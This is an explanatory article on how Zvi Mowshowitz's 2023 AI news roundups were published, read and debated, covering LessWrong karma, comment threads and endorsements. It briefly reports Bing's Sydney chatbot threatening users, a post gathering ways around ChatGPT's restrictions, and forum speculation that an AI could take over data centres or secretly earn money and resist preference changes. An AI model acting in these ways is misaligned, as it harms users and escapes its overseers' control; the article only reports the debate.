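# How Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 AI roundups were published and received

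## How the roundups were published and what is known of their readership

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a blog about AI, rationality, policy and games. In February 2023 he began a numbered series of long weekly roundups of AI news ("AI #1: Sydney and Bing", "AI #2" and so on), which combine links, quotations and his own commentary. He also writes long posts on single events or documents. He published everything free on Substack, a platform that puts posts on the web and emails them to subscribers. Full copies also appeared on WordPress, an older blogging service, and on LessWrong, a discussion forum founded around rationality. LessWrong is a main meeting place for people concerned with existential risk from AI, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. Mowshowitz shares this concern, and when pressed for a number in 2023, he guessed the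 chance of doom at 50%.

### From Covid to AI

In *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, an interview released by the podcast The Cognitive Revolution on 11 July 2023, Mowshowitz described how he came to write about AI. He had been a competitive gamer, then a trader, and had tried to start a few businesses. He had followed the argument about AI since Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated online whether a machine intelligence might rapidly improve itself, and he expected things to go badly by default. But he had deliberately avoided taking up the subject because he thought his mathematics was too weak for the theoretical work of the time and that others were better equipped.

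Mowshowitz published his first post on the coronavirus on 2 March 2020. On 17 April he published his first weekly Covid post, "without realizing what I was doing", as he puts it in his welcome post for new subscribers. The weekly posts continued for more than two years. When they ended, he joked on Twitter that weekly AI posts would replace them, and people replied that they wanted them. He tried it, and in July 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he had written more than 10,000 words a week ever since.

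When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Mowshowitz gathered the tricks users found on the first day to get around its restrictions into one post. It became his second most visited post of the year. That December, he observed that hardly anyone else was compiling such short-lived material, that the work took him little time, and that readers got a lot out of it. He resolved to do more of it.

AI #1, published on 21 February 2023, follows the pattern of Mowshowitz's earlier posts. Microsoft had just added a chatbot, known as Sydney, to its Bing search engine, and it was threatening and insulting users and, in one case, professing love to a reporter. Mowshowitz aimed to be accessible to people who did not know LessWrong or its concepts, and asked those who did to excuse the explanations. He planned to leave out most things that had not come to light that week, almost everything technical,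 and speculation about the road to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). He called himself an amateur and expected that people who knew more would find things to correct. Publishing quickly left him little chance to get their notes beforehand, so most corrections would have to come after publication.

*AI #45* was the first issue of 2024, so the series ran to 44 numbered issues in 2023. The first came out just under 45 weeks before the end of the year, so Mowshowitz barely missed a week. The format settled early. *AI #27*, from the end of August, had 25 sections, starting with what language models were and were not good for, then covering image generation, jobs and regulation, and ending with the arguments over whether AI will kill everyone and a page of jokes. The table of contents put the week's most important sections in bold. LessWrong estimated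 the reading time for *AI #21*, from July, at 64 minutes.

### Three sites and several copies

Mowshowitz first published the blog on WordPress. Posting on LessWrong as Zvi, he complained that WordPress had replaced a working editor with one that did not work. The new editor had already lost one of his posts, and he kept getting errors saying he lacked permissions. Restoring the old editor, if that was possible at all, required a paid upgrade, which he called ransom money. LessWrong's team offered to host the blog on an account with spare room, and other readers recommended running his own copy of WordPress with a free plug-in that restores the old editor. He stayed where he was and wrote his drafts in Google Docs, and later in LessWrong's own editor.

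A Substack representative then suggested that he move there. Most of the people he had heard from by then favoured switching, and he was inclined to do it, but before deciding he listed the pros and cons for his readers in case he had missed something. One reader warned that Substack was trying to make a name for itself, so it would attract controversy, then pressure, and would probably fold, whereas nobody blames WordPress for what a blogger writes on it. Another disliked having less control over how the blog would look. A third recommended Ghost, an open-source rival, which Mowshowitz publicly weighed against Substack. Ghost had better analytics, full customisation and lower costs for an audience of the size he expected. Substack could bring in some new readers, though he was unsure how many, and had users who had already entered their card details.

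Mowshowitz settled on Substack, moving there in or around 2021. He counted 2022 as his first year on the platform, and *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a 2026 entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, dates the newsletter's founding to five years earlier.

Mowshowitz still kept his WordPress blog going. On its About page, he explains that he supports both versions "for now", that readers can comment at either, and that Substack is primary. That wording dates from 2026, but the arrangement was already in place in the series' first year. In a December welcome post, *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*, Zvi (2023) told readers of the copy that the primary version was on Substack and that the copy included everything published there.

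To prepare each 2023 roundup, Mowshowitz worked through his Twitter lists and RSS feeds during the week. He dealt immediately with anything that took under two minutes and opened the rest in separate windows to sort into sections later. He wrote the prose himself because he found language models very bad at summarising the things he wrote about. Substack emailed the finished post to subscribers and published it on the web. The text also went up on WordPress, and LessWrong carried an imported copy with its own comment thread. The LessWrong copy linked to WordPress, so forum readers who clicked through to "the original" reached the secondary version. The notes to the July podcast interview linked to Substack, while The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta*, a later episode with Mowshowitz, sent listeners to WordPress.

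These copies were not updated at the same time. In a note under the LessWrong copy of AI #1, Mowshowitz said he was editing the post in real time in response to late feedback. The newest text was on Substack, and he would have the LessWrong copy re-imported once he had finished. He described the changes as minor, but until the re-import, two people discussing AI #1 could have been reading slightly different texts.

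One commenter on that copy spotted a missing "no" in a sentence meant to say that no one understands the insides of language models. Another pointed out that an example Mowshowitz had described as a translation from Russian was really a request to translate English into Ukrainian. The Substack text still has "Russian", with a note in parentheses that the language is Ukrainian.

Mowshowitz can rewrite a web page at any time, but he can't change an email once Substack has sent it. On the About page he warns that corrections after posting are common because he writes quickly, and he suggests clicking through to the website for the most accurate version. He promises to do his best to fix errors online when someone points them out, and says he may add a correction for an important error to a later post for people who read the emails. A subscriber who read only the emailed version of a 2023 roundup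 may therefore never have seen a small fix, and would have seen a large one a week late at best. It is hard to judge how often this mattered, because "common" and "minor" are his own descriptions of the corrections.

Audio versions have the same problem, because a recording preserves whatever text it was made from. The Nonlinear Library, which uses text-to-speech software to record writing from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, turned his LessWrong posts into episodes. Its version of the December welcome post includes the notice that the primary version is elsewhere. LessWrong announced AI narration for all new posts on 20 July 2023, the day AI #21 came out, and six weeks later AI #27 had a link to an audio version near the top. Mowshowitz takes in speech slowly and prefers transcripts to podcasts. He told Labenz that listening to his posts seemed absurd to him when people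 could just read them.

The roundups were free. A paid subscription unlocked nothing, and on the About page Mowshowitz asks people not to buy one unless they want to give him money and can afford to. In a typical appeal, in *AI #45*, he welcomes both paid subscriptions and donations to Balsa Research, a small policy nonprofit he runs. He writes that the money motivates him, helps justify the hours and could pay for help. He also gives free access, speed and the cost of verification as reasons he cannot fully fact-check everything. Anyone may republish the posts with his name and a link back, though sites that normally pay guest authors have to pay him too.

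### How many people read them

Any estimate of growth has to start from Mowshowitz's own review of 2022, written two months before the series began. He called that year a mixed bag and said his reach had grown slowly. He gave few numbers, but one was that perhaps a quarter of users click on even a single link in a giant post. A reader objected that this figure depends on who counts as a user, because the total includes people who leave after reading a sentence and may count twice those who start on a phone and finish on a computer.

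Mowshowitz's weekly Covid posts are the closest thing to a forecast of the AI roundups' readership. Only one of them made his top twenty for 2022. It was also the only one to get substantially more views than his median post, which he attributed to a link. He added that, on the figures he had, not many people go back to a post months or years later. The weekly posts seem to have had regular readers and to have attracted many more only when someone else linked to them.

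No dated subscriber or traffic figures for 2023 have surfaced, either for the start of the series or for the end of the year. The roundups probably gained readers that year as the public discovered chatbots, but the public record doesn't show whether the gain was small or large.

The only subscriber figure in circulation is from Reletter's 2026 entry, which lists "Hundreds of paid subscribers". This is a rough range from more than two years after the 2023 roundups, and it covers only people who chose to pay for a newsletter they could read for free. Estimating the 2023 readership from it would be guesswork.

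Even the figures on Mowshowitz's Substack dashboard would not show exactly how many people read the roundups. Someone could read every 2023 roundup on WordPress or LessWrong without appearing on the Substack list. LessWrong users could also subscribe to an author and receive each new post by email, and other people followed by RSS or listened to a recording. Many Substack subscribers presumably skipped the roundups, since the same list received his posts on housing, fertility and other subjects.

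In the 2026 revision of his welcome post, Mowshowitz still names "On Car Seats as Contraception" as his top post by hits. That post, from 2022, argues that car-seat requirements reduce births enough to justify repeal. If the ranking is current, no roundup from 2023 or later has had more hits, but it may be out of date because he kept much of the older text when he revised the page. The ranking also may not cover both sites, since he describes a post about container stacking at the Port of Long Beach as one of his all-time top posts "in its original form on WordPress", which sounds like a separate count. He also mentions that he lost subscribers whenever he published posts about gaming, and so nearly stopped writing them.

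When Labenz asked about his audience in July 2023, Mowshowitz said he was writing for people who can and want to take in massive amounts of dense information, and that he relied on them to pass it on in simpler form to everyone else. He conceded that he would not read 10,000 words a week on most topics himself, even if they were very good. He hoped the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were reading or, failing that, anyone at those companies who could bring the main ideas to them.

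This reader is very different from the newcomer Mowshowitz had in mind in AI #1, and he never fully chose between them. In the December welcome post he was still trying to make every post work as an entry point, but he admitted that his writing could be intimidating and told new subscribers not to be afraid to skip.

A new member of Anthropic's product team, writing in a personal capacity, commented on the LessWrong copy of AI #1, thanking Mowshowitz for an interesting post "as usual".

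## Votes and arguments on LessWrong

LessWrong users vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Votes from established users count more. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, lists each post with its karma, number of comments and estimated reading time. The table compares three of the summer's roundups with five of Mowshowitz's other posts from 2023.

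| Post | Kind | Date in 2023 | Karma | Comments | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI #18: The Great Debate Debate | AI roundup | 29 June | 47 | 9 | 52 |
| AI #21: The Cup Overfloweth | AI roundup | 20 July | 47 | 4 | 64 |
| AI #25: Inflection Point | AI roundup | 17 August | 59 | 9 | 36 |
| Childhood Roundup #3 | Other roundup | 10 October | 49 | 3 | 30 |
| Anthropic Observations | Single topic | 25 July | 104 | 1 | 10 |
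| OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce | Single topic | 11 July | 150 | 40 | 49 |
| AI: Practical Advice for the Worried | Single topic | 1 March | 155 | 49 | 16 |
| Book Review: Going Infinite | Single topic | 24 October | 246 | 113 | 97 |

LessWrong voters seem to have preferred posts with one subject, whatever the subject was. Every single-topic post in the table has far more karma than any roundup. Length doesn't explain the gap, because the longest post also has the most karma, and the Superalignment post has about three times the karma of AI #18 at nearly the same length. Subject doesn't explain it either, because Mowshowitz's roundup about children scored about the same as his roundups about AI.

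The roundups still did well by the forum's standards. AI #18 has the most karma of the 11 posts dated 29 June, and AI #21 ranks fourth of the 17 dated 20 July. Other regular digests on LessWrong usually did worse. Two issues of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter from the same summer have six points each and no comments, and two issues of a weekly list of alignment research from October have 32 and 22 points. Mowshowitz was already well known on the forum, which may explain some of the difference.

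AI #21 has an estimated reading time of 64 minutes, or about 16,000 words at 250 words a minute, a typical rate for such estimates. AI #25 would be about 9,000 words.

Karma is a poor guide to how many people read a post. People who read a roundup by email could vote only if they went to LessWrong and logged in, and a few established users could change the total more than a larger number of new ones. The totals also keep changing. An unrelated short post from 23 July 2023 has 21 points in one saved copy of the archive and 28 in another. Readers could also comment on Substack and WordPress, so a roundup with four comments on LessWrong may have had many more elsewhere.

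The sample is also small, with three of the 44 roundups, all from the same eight weeks. The Superalignment and "Practical Advice" posts come from a ranking of the year's posts by karma, so they probably overstate the karma of single-topic posts as a group. "Anthropic Observations" comes from a listing by date and still has about twice the karma of a roundup. It has only one comment, though, so votes don't measure how much people argued.

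### Does delaying AI cost lives?

The longest argument under AI #1 began with a comment addressed to Mowshowitz. If he was wrong and people could control advanced AI, the commenter argued, a machine as capable as he expected could easily cure ageing, so every year of delay meant choosing to let 1.6% of humanity die. The commenter blamed doctors and drug regulators for preventable deaths during Covid and looked forward to AI replacing them. The commenter also doubted that delay would make AI safer. Even 50 years might not be enough, they argued, because researchers probably had to build real AGIs and make them fail in controlled settings before learning to align them.

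The 1.6% is about twice the true figure. Roughly 60 million of the world's eight billion or so people die each year, which is 0.75%. The commenter later admitted to sloppy googling but said the argument would hold even if the number were 0.0001.

According to the first reply, whether to delay depends "entirely and critically" on the probability that AI is uncontrollable. If the probability is low, delay is a terrible idea. As it rises, the two options become equally good, and beyond that point delay is clearly right. Delay can be right even though its downsides are certain and its benefits are not. The same was true of preparing for a pandemic before 2019, and governments should have done it anyway.

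If we count only people alive today, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of at most 0.75% of humanity, so by rough arithmetic it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. That threshold would be 1.6 points with the commenter's original figure and 0.01 points with 0.0001, so a smaller figure weakens the case against delay.

Another participant objected that delay makes sense only if the extra time gives people a better chance of making AI safer, and that otherwise there is very little reason to postpone the inevitable. LessWrong has separate votes for whether a comment is good and whether it is right, and the next person upvoted this comment but marked strong disagreement with it. They wrote that even a few days' delay has value because good things are still good if they last a finite time. They conceded that if the risk is low enough, the ongoing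 deaths matter more.

This last argument depends on how long the people saved by AI would go on to live, which the thread didn't discuss. Mowshowitz's own guess was a 50% chance of doom. Suppose a year's delay doesn't change that. The delay then gives eight billion people one more year each if AI is going to kill everyone, but deprives 60 million people of the rest of their lives if it isn't. The expected gain and loss are equal if those 60 million would otherwise have lived about 133 more years each. Anyone who expects AI to abolish ageing should expect more than that, so the original commenter has a decent case on this narrower point.

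The commenter's own defence was weaker. They repeated that the yearly deaths were almost certain and the probability of doom was "highly uncertain". That is true, but the calculation still has to include an uncertain probability, as the pandemic comparison was meant to show.

### Would a shortage of chips slow it down?

The same commenter thought that AGI built by extending current methods would be safe. It would work on an assigned task for a limited session, shut down if it met conditions outside its training, and afterwards wipe whatever it had stored. They saw abuse as the danger, since whoever had the login, and that person's boss, would have more power than anyone in history.

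An opponent replied that such systems might be powerful enough that humans would no longer decide whether to build more advanced ones. The commenter asked how that would happen, and why a system that fills out tax forms would try to take over a data centre when it had no training in doing so and got no reward for it. The opponent answered that the first human hackers had no training in hacking either, and that humans can handle unfamiliar situations, so an AI that was better than humans at most things would be better at that too. The opponent didn't expect the early, weak AGIs to kill everyone on their own, but did expect them to speed up the creation of AGIs that could.

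The commenter then set out four levels of AI. The lowest was subhuman AGI, such as Google's PaLM-E, a model that can control a robot. The second was AGI with the range of an average human. The third was "low superintelligence", which soundly beats humans at most tasks but is still short of computing power, data or robots. The fourth was "high superintelligence", limited only by the laws of physics. The commenter believed engineers could reach low superintelligence safely, in several years and for more than $100 billion. After a few days' thought, the opponent still could not see what "magic barrier" would keep the step from low to high superintelligence under human control.

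The commenter argued that the barrier was mostly hardware. Each attempt to train a model at full scale cost millions of dollars, and finding something much better than current designs would take many attempts. More money wouldn't help much, because factories make only so many AI chips each quarter and need time to expand. The opponent replied that companies were investing billions, and that a low superintelligence could earn its own money and set up companies without humans noticing. The commenter answered that money couldn't buy chips that hadn't been made, and that investors eventually get impatient. The commenter expected superintelligence and self-replicating factories to take 20 years or more of steady growth, at 10% to 50% a year, and contrasted this with the "overnight" scenario, in which someone changes a configuration file and an AI fills the earth with grey goo within days.

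If that range of growth rates applies to computing power, 20 years at 10% a year gives less than seven times as much, and 20 years at 50% gives about 3,300 times. The commenter also believed that a high superintelligence would need thousands or millions of times the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Twenty years would be enough only if growth were close to 50% a year and the requirement were in the low thousands.

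The opponent's best point was to ask whether cheap improvements like Alpaca, a chatbot from Stanford, were supposed to be a one-off. A fixed supply of chips does more work every year if the software gets better, so we can't predict how fast AI will advance just by counting chips. The commenter went back to discussing the supply of chips and never really answered this.

Both were discussing GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, so the argument was still going at least three weeks after Mowshowitz published AI #1. By then he had published several more issues.

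### Corrections, thanks and the word "alignment"

Most comments under AI #1 were shorter and unrelated to this dispute. Besides the two slips already mentioned, one reader wanted to correct the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out all value in the universe. They argued that alien civilisations would presumably have built their own superintelligences, so ours would eventually run into defended borders. Another reader doubted this because the sun is still there. Two readers disagreed over whether chatbots would ruin Google's search business or help it sell better-targeted advertising. Another noticed how many browser tabs Mowshowitz had open and recommended a Firefox extension.

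One reader found the post "extremely helpful" but decided not to discuss Sydney with friends after all, for fear of causing panic. Another read it shortly before an Ash Wednesday service called "To Dust You Shall Return" and said they had not been emotionally ready. A third thanked Mowshowitz again for compiling the posts and said the Bing episode had pushed them to look deeper into AI safety.

One commenter recommended a podcast interview with Yudkowsky as an introduction, then edited the comment ten times, turning it into a log of what Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others were tweeting about AI risk well into March.

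The Anthropic employee was one of the company's new product staff, whom Mowshowitz had mentioned in the post, and was replying to that mention. They endorsed "collaborative (or at least, communicative) community norms", said they tried to talk regularly with people across the community, and hoped to meet some of them at two events in Berkeley that week. They were friendly and did not discuss Anthropic's plans.

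Some corrections went well beyond typos. In AI #11, from May, Mowshowitz passed on a claim that a trader could have earned 500% by letting ChatGPT judge headlines, and said he did not believe it. A commenter who had read the article explained what was wrong. Companies usually release news after the market closes at 4pm. The article measured each return from that close to the next day's close, so if news came out at 6pm, the imaginary trader bought at the 4pm price, before the news was out. The price would already have moved by the time anyone could trade in quantity.

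AI #11 also started an argument about terminology. Mowshowitz wrote that talking about "AI alignment" was not going so well. He had been using "AI existential risk", which he thought would be harder to misunderstand or co-opt, though he suspected that people would steal any good replacement. One commenter had little sympathy, because Yudkowsky had defined alignment as the whole research topic of building advanced machines that lead to good outcomes in the real world. The commenter argued that this definition was so broad that Yudkowsky couldn't object when other people applied the word to whatever they thought led to good outcomes. The commenter preferred "intent alignment", usually taken to mean that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants, and predicted that Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, would be frustrated forever if it kept using language to steer the debate.

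Another commenter objected that alignment sounds like an alternative to control in ordinary English, so using it to cover both would confuse people, like defining dogs as pets that bark or meow. A third suggested "AI omnicide risk" as shorter and clearer, and Yudkowsky grudgingly approved. The disagreement went beyond wording. Mowshowitz had argued that nobody can align a system that is already superintelligent, because it would not let them change its preferences. One reader replied that this started "about three steps in", and that Mowshowitz first had to show that control could not work, that such a system must have goals of its own, and that it would want to keep them.

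Some later threads were just as combative. In June, a commenter on AI #16 accused LessWrong, and Mowshowitz in particular, of hostility to empirical evidence, then retracted all but the first paragraph of the comment.

### How far Mowshowitz took part

Commenters often addressed Mowshowitz by name but mostly argued with each other. His only recognisable contributions under AI #1 are a notice that he was still editing the post and a short follow-up that it looked stable for now. He said more under AI #11. A reader asked why the musician Grimes appeared four times in one issue, when someone like the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton seemed more worth hearing from. He answered that the people he followed had been talking about her that week, and that she was trying things and thinking about them, which too few people were doing. Another reader wanted the roundups gathered into one of LessWrong's "sequences",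 which group related posts, to make them easier to share. He was happy for the moderators to automate this but hesitated to take on another weekly chore.

Some years later, a reviewer complained that Mowshowitz had misrepresented him in a roundup of book reviews. Mowshowitz replied at length, then warned that he was "highly unreliable" at reading LessWrong comments, even on his own posts, and said that a private message or an email would reach him. He also said that he avoided one group of AI commentators because they reminded him of early LessWrong, where he expected people to lecture him, yell at him and downvote him.

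In *All of Zvi's Comments + Replies*, Zvi was more reassuring on another occasion. He told a critic that he read such comments, "if not always right away", and considered them, though he didn't know if they were worth the critic's effort. Simple corrections were more likely to change a post. When a reader told him that OpenAI's model was called o1, not GPT-o1, he fixed it throughout the post and blamed the name.

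## The case for: a news digest that others relied on

In 2023, AI news came out on Twitter, in papers and on podcasts, and much of it went stale within days. The case for the roundups is that one well-informed person could go through all of it, decide what mattered and explain why, which saved readers the work.

### Why gather it in one place?

Mowshowitz opened *AI #11: In Search of a Moat*, from May, by asking readers if they remembered the start of the week. Everyone had been talking about a leaked memo in which a Google employee argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage over competitors, and that the future belonged to open-source models. By the time he posted, people had mostly forgotten the memo and moved on to topics such as a new Google product. Someone who had been offline all week could learn from the roundup that the memo existed, and that Mowshowitz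 wasn't convinced by its arguments but thought it was closer to the truth than he would have said a few months earlier.

He already had some evidence that people wanted compilations. His list of ChatGPT tricks, which he had bet no one else would compile, was his second most visited post of 2022, and the third was a compilation about the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. All the FTX news was breaking on Twitter, he found traditional media useless, and he saw no other "one stop shop" for working out what had happened. His post, which he called at least three posts in one, gave a timeline of the events he was confident about, then the things people had said that seemed worth knowing, and then his own opinions.

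Two of his three most visited posts in 2022 were compilations of a fast-moving story. But each covered a single event, and his weekly Covid posts got much less traffic. The figures are better evidence that readers wanted the news compiled in a crisis than that they wanted it every Thursday. They also don't measure how much regular readers valued the weekly posts.

Mowshowitz had competition. Jack Clark's *Import AI* covered technical advances and policy debates each week and included a short story. TLDR AI sent a daily email about new tools, the Center for AI Safety wrote for people with no technical background, and Jeffrey Ding's *ChinAI* translated Chinese sources. The roundups were unusual in trying to cover nearly all of these subjects, with an opinion on most of them.

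The roundups' quotes and summaries were more useful to readers than a list of links would have been. Under AI #18, a LessWrong reader asked Mowshowitz to copy more tweets into the text, because Twitter links were now "effectively dead" for them. The best workaround on offer was to open the links through Nitter, a slow alternative site for viewing Twitter. Mowshowitz answered that he made a judgment call about what most people would want, and that almost no one clicked the links anyway. If he was right about the clicks, most readers saw only what he chose to quote or describe, and trusted him about the rest.

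Some readers had learned to trust Mowshowitz during the pandemic. In February 2021 Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog *Astral Codex Ten*, said that bloggers he trusted had repeatedly contradicted the official experts over the past year and turned out to be right. He called Mowshowitz "the first name to come to mind", in a passage quoted in the *Zvi Mowshowitz* entry of an online index of the blog. Alexander acknowledged the risk of selection bias, but said it had been the same couple of bloggers throughout. A subscriber commenting on Mowshowitz's welcome post had followed him since early Covid because the posts "aimed at understanding the situation rather than pushing any sort of agenda". Being right about Covid doesn't make anyone right about AI, but it helps explain why people were willing to rely on him to read the AI news for them.

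### What an issue offered

*AI #27*, from the end of August, is a fairly typical issue. After the introduction and contents, it has a section called "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility". "Mundane utility" is Mowshowitz's term for the practical value people can get from AI, as opposed to its possible effects on the human race. That week's uses included summarising and taking a class. The next section is always the reverse, "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", which he summed up that week as "Not reliably or robustly, anyway."

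The next section covered GPT-4 and included a joke about the name "Enterprise", which OpenAI had just given to its version of ChatGPT for businesses. The section on image generation covered watermarks and a faster version of SDXL, an image model that anyone could download. Sections on deepfakes and jobs followed. A reader who only wanted to know what the tools could do that week could have stopped there.

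The middle of the issue was more like a list of notices. In "Get Involved", Mowshowitz posted a job opening and asked readers to send in more. "Introducing" presented a technique called Graph of Thoughts, and "In Other AI News" covered investments by the chip company Nvidia and a paralysed woman who regained her voice with the help of AI. A section on China pointed to a new blog about AI safety there.

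The last part of a roundup was usually for people who were worried about existential risk, or who wanted to know why others were. *AI #13: Potential Algorithmic Improvements* has 32 entries in its contents. A section near the end covers why it is hard to design safety tests that work when you need them. The next lists people who were worried about AI killing everyone, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister of Israel. Mowshowitz thought Bennett "if anything gets a little ahead of himself". He then reviewed Google's latest statement about existential risk ("not so great") and gave a separate section to people who were less worried, including the economists Alex Tabarrok and Garett Jones. Jones argued at length that intelligence doesn't much matter.

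In the same issue, Mowshowitz complained that Bing's chatbot had become much less useful because it favoured MSN news so heavily over links. The mixture was odd, but readers worried about extinction needed to know what current models could do, and readers who came for tips would at least see that Bengio was worried.

Occasionally a roundup also told readers how to act on the news. In *AI #17: The Litany*, from June, Mowshowitz reported that the British government had put Ian Hogarth in charge of a £100 million taskforce on AI safety. He considered this the best chance of reducing the risk of extinction and linked to a form for anyone who could help. Nobody seems to have published how many of his readers filled it in.

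### Recommendations in the first half of the year

The earliest recommendation may be a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. When someone there posted a list of AI safety newsletters and asked what was missing, a reader suggested Mowshowitz, who "does a pretty in-depth AI news round up every week or two now". The reader noted that the roundups weren't exclusively about safety but often gave his "safety-informed perspective" on other news. The comment's date is uncertain, but "every week or two now" sounds as if it was written in the series' first months, before the reader knew how regular it was.

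The list does include his blog, under newsletters on related topics. This is weaker evidence than the comment, because the compiler warned that they had not read much of some newsletters on the list.

The economist Russ Roberts interviewed Mowshowitz for his podcast EconTalk on 27 June 2023 and called the blog a "fantastic, detailed, in-depth compendium every week". Only 17 numbered roundups had come out by then, but "every week" shows that Roberts was praising the series rather than a single post. This is the clearest endorsement of the roundups in 2023 from someone with a large audience outside the rationalist community.

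Nathan Labenz interviewed Mowshowitz two weeks later on The Cognitive Revolution. The episode notes called Mowshowitz an "information hyperprocessor" whose "extremely clear summaries" helped educated people keep up with the news. This is almost exactly the argument for a digest, though the podcast was promoting its own guest, and Roberts was also being nice to a guest. Still, both hosts could have invited many other people in the summer of 2023, and the amount Mowshowitz read was a large part of what made him worth inviting.

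### The OpenAI board crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days most of the staff had threatened to leave, and the company agreed in principle to take Altman back. For Mowshowitz, the situation resembled the FTX collapse, with news arriving in fragments and very few people able to say what was going on. *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (Mowshowitz, 2023) laid out the events in a long bulleted list, beginning with a parody of the Gettysburg Address.

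On 22 November the writer of a small personal blog recommended the list as a "detailed and fascinating summary" of how and why everything had happened. On LessWrong, a commenter under *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023) put a link labelled "Zvi" beside a citation of a New York Times report that Altman had attacked Helen Toner, one of the directors.

That same day Mowshowitz published his own explanation, *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (Zvi, 2023), which treated the firing as one move in a long fight over who controlled the company. Altman could count on two of the six board seats, his own and his ally Greg Brockman's. The board's only real powers were to choose its own members and to hire or fire the chief executive. In October Toner had co-written a paper that criticised OpenAI, and Altman used it against her. Removing her could have tipped the board his way. The other four directors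 fired him first, while they still had the votes.

Mowshowitz later said that people had widely linked to this post "as the best explanation of events". When some asked if he had private sources, he said he had almost none, and that he had put together the key information, all of which was public.

Mowshowitz's claim that the post was "widely linked" is plausible, but little supports it apart from his word. The Nonlinear Library recorded the post, as it did many LessWrong posts. One reader liked it enough to make another AI narration and put it on Patreon. The personal blog had recommended the earlier list of facts, not this post. No link from a large news outlet or a well-known journalist that November has surfaced. The post probably did get many links from people who already followed AI safety, who would have been the most interested in a long post about board seats.

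Readers who commented on *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* disagreed about how good its explanation was. One called it a "great post" and thought it correctly identified much of what was going on, given the limited information available. Another thought Mowshowitz had trusted the New York Times too much. This reader wrote that Altman probably had sent an email about Toner's paper, but that the newspaper only implied the email had set everything off, and Mowshowitz's story depended on that being true. A third defended the story, arguing that Altman had reportedly sent the email to other people at OpenAI, which is very different from complaining to Toner herself.

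Mowshowitz had been more careful than this critic acknowledged. He wrote near the top that "we do not know what motivated the board", and that Altman's move had only "likely" played a part. But he also claimed that Altman started the fight. A third commenter, who found his coverage "generally superior", objected to that one claim because Mowshowitz had presented an inference as a fact. Even most of the people involved might not know who started it.

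Commenters also questioned whether the board had to choose between firing Altman and letting him take over. One asked why the directors couldn't have filled the empty seats with people who agreed with them. The reply was that this would have amounted to a vote of no confidence while leaving Altman in a position to retaliate. Another reader pointed out that the four directors were not a stable bloc, since one of them, Ilya Sutskever, changed sides as soon as the employees revolted.

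LessWrong was a friendly place to publish the post. A commenter speaking for Lightcone, which runs the site, mentioned that Mowshowitz was on the board of Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, the charity that handles its money. People still criticised the post in detail, and having the whole story in one place made that easier.

Mowshowitz returned to the subject much later in *OpenAI #12: Battle of the Board Redux*, which LessWrong also released as audio. He still believed that Altman's conduct had merited the firing. He was judging his own work, so his view can't settle whether he got it right.

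### What the press and other bloggers did

On 13 December 2023 Vox published an opinion article by Mowshowitz, "We're still in a fight for survival when it comes to AI safety". The editors evidently thought he had something to say to a general audience, but Vox was not reporting on his newsletter or recommending it.

No large news outlet is known to have covered the series in 2023, which is surprising for a newsletter that some people considered essential. Journalists may have been reading it without saying so, as Mowshowitz hoped the heads of AI companies were, but there is no way to count silent readers.

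Widely read bloggers do not appear to have promoted the roundups much either. The index of Alexander's blog lists five mentions of Mowshowitz between February 2021 and May 2024. One passage lists him 54th and describes him as a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic who often beat Alexander at forecasting. Another is about a talk on parenting. None of the passages quoted in the index recommends the AI roundups. This is weak evidence that Alexander ignored the series, because the index may miss places where he wrote only "Zvi", as most people in these circles do.

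Mowshowitz argued with Tyler Cowen, the economist behind the blog *Marginal Revolution*. He wrote a separate response to Cowen on existential risk, and in AI #18 he addressed Cowen's claim that an article in *Nature* showed the debate was lost. No 2023 recommendation of the roundups from Cowen has turned up.

### Later judgments

By 2024 his reputation had spread, at least among people interested in AI risk. In the introduction to its interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, the career advice group 80,000 Hours assumes that many listeners already know him as a "superhuman information-absorbing-and-processing machine".

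In May 2024 Alexander finally relied on Mowshowitz for AI, in the post "Zvi on California's AI Bill". People disagreed about what the bill would do, and Alexander turned to Mowshowitz because he had "looked at it more closely". This is a good example of one person doing the reading for others, though Alexander was using an article and a long FAQ about one bill, not a roundup.

The strongest endorsement of the series itself is *Who I Follow*, a 2026 LessWrong post by someone who writes an AI newsletter and spends several hours a day trying to keep up with the field. It ranks Mowshowitz first in a top ten: "If I could only follow one person, it would unquestionably be Zvi." The post praises his comprehensive coverage and consistently solid insight, warns about how much he writes, and gives a roundup, AI #163, as an example.

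Even this admirer didn't think Mowshowitz caught everything. They wrote that *Transformer*, another weekly newsletter, often had news that wasn't in many of their other feeds, and that the *AI Safety Newsletter* was perhaps the best single place for the latest safety news.

Mowshowitz was still writing the roundups in December 2026. He told readers in *AI #197* that he was back from vacation, working seven days a week again, and still behind (Mowshowitz, 2026).

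## The case against: length, selection and short life

### Too long to finish

The newsletter writer who ranked Mowshowitz first in 2026 read everything he posted in the first half of that April "because I'm insane," but advised everyone else to skim. Those 11 posts totaled about 97,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. That pace is about four times the weekly output Mowshowitz described in July 2023, so the advice applies only partly to the early roundups.

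Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint about himself in December 2022, before the series began. In *Looking Back on Posts From 2022*, he admitted that he had written long posts without taking the time to write shorter ones. When he reread "On Bounded Distrust", his essay on how far to believe the media, he couldn't point to clearly wasted sections, but he still found it too long and thought it unreasonable to ask anyone to read the whole thing. He promised a practical version of 2,000 words or less. He later published "How to Bounded Distrust", which he includes among his ten best early posts.

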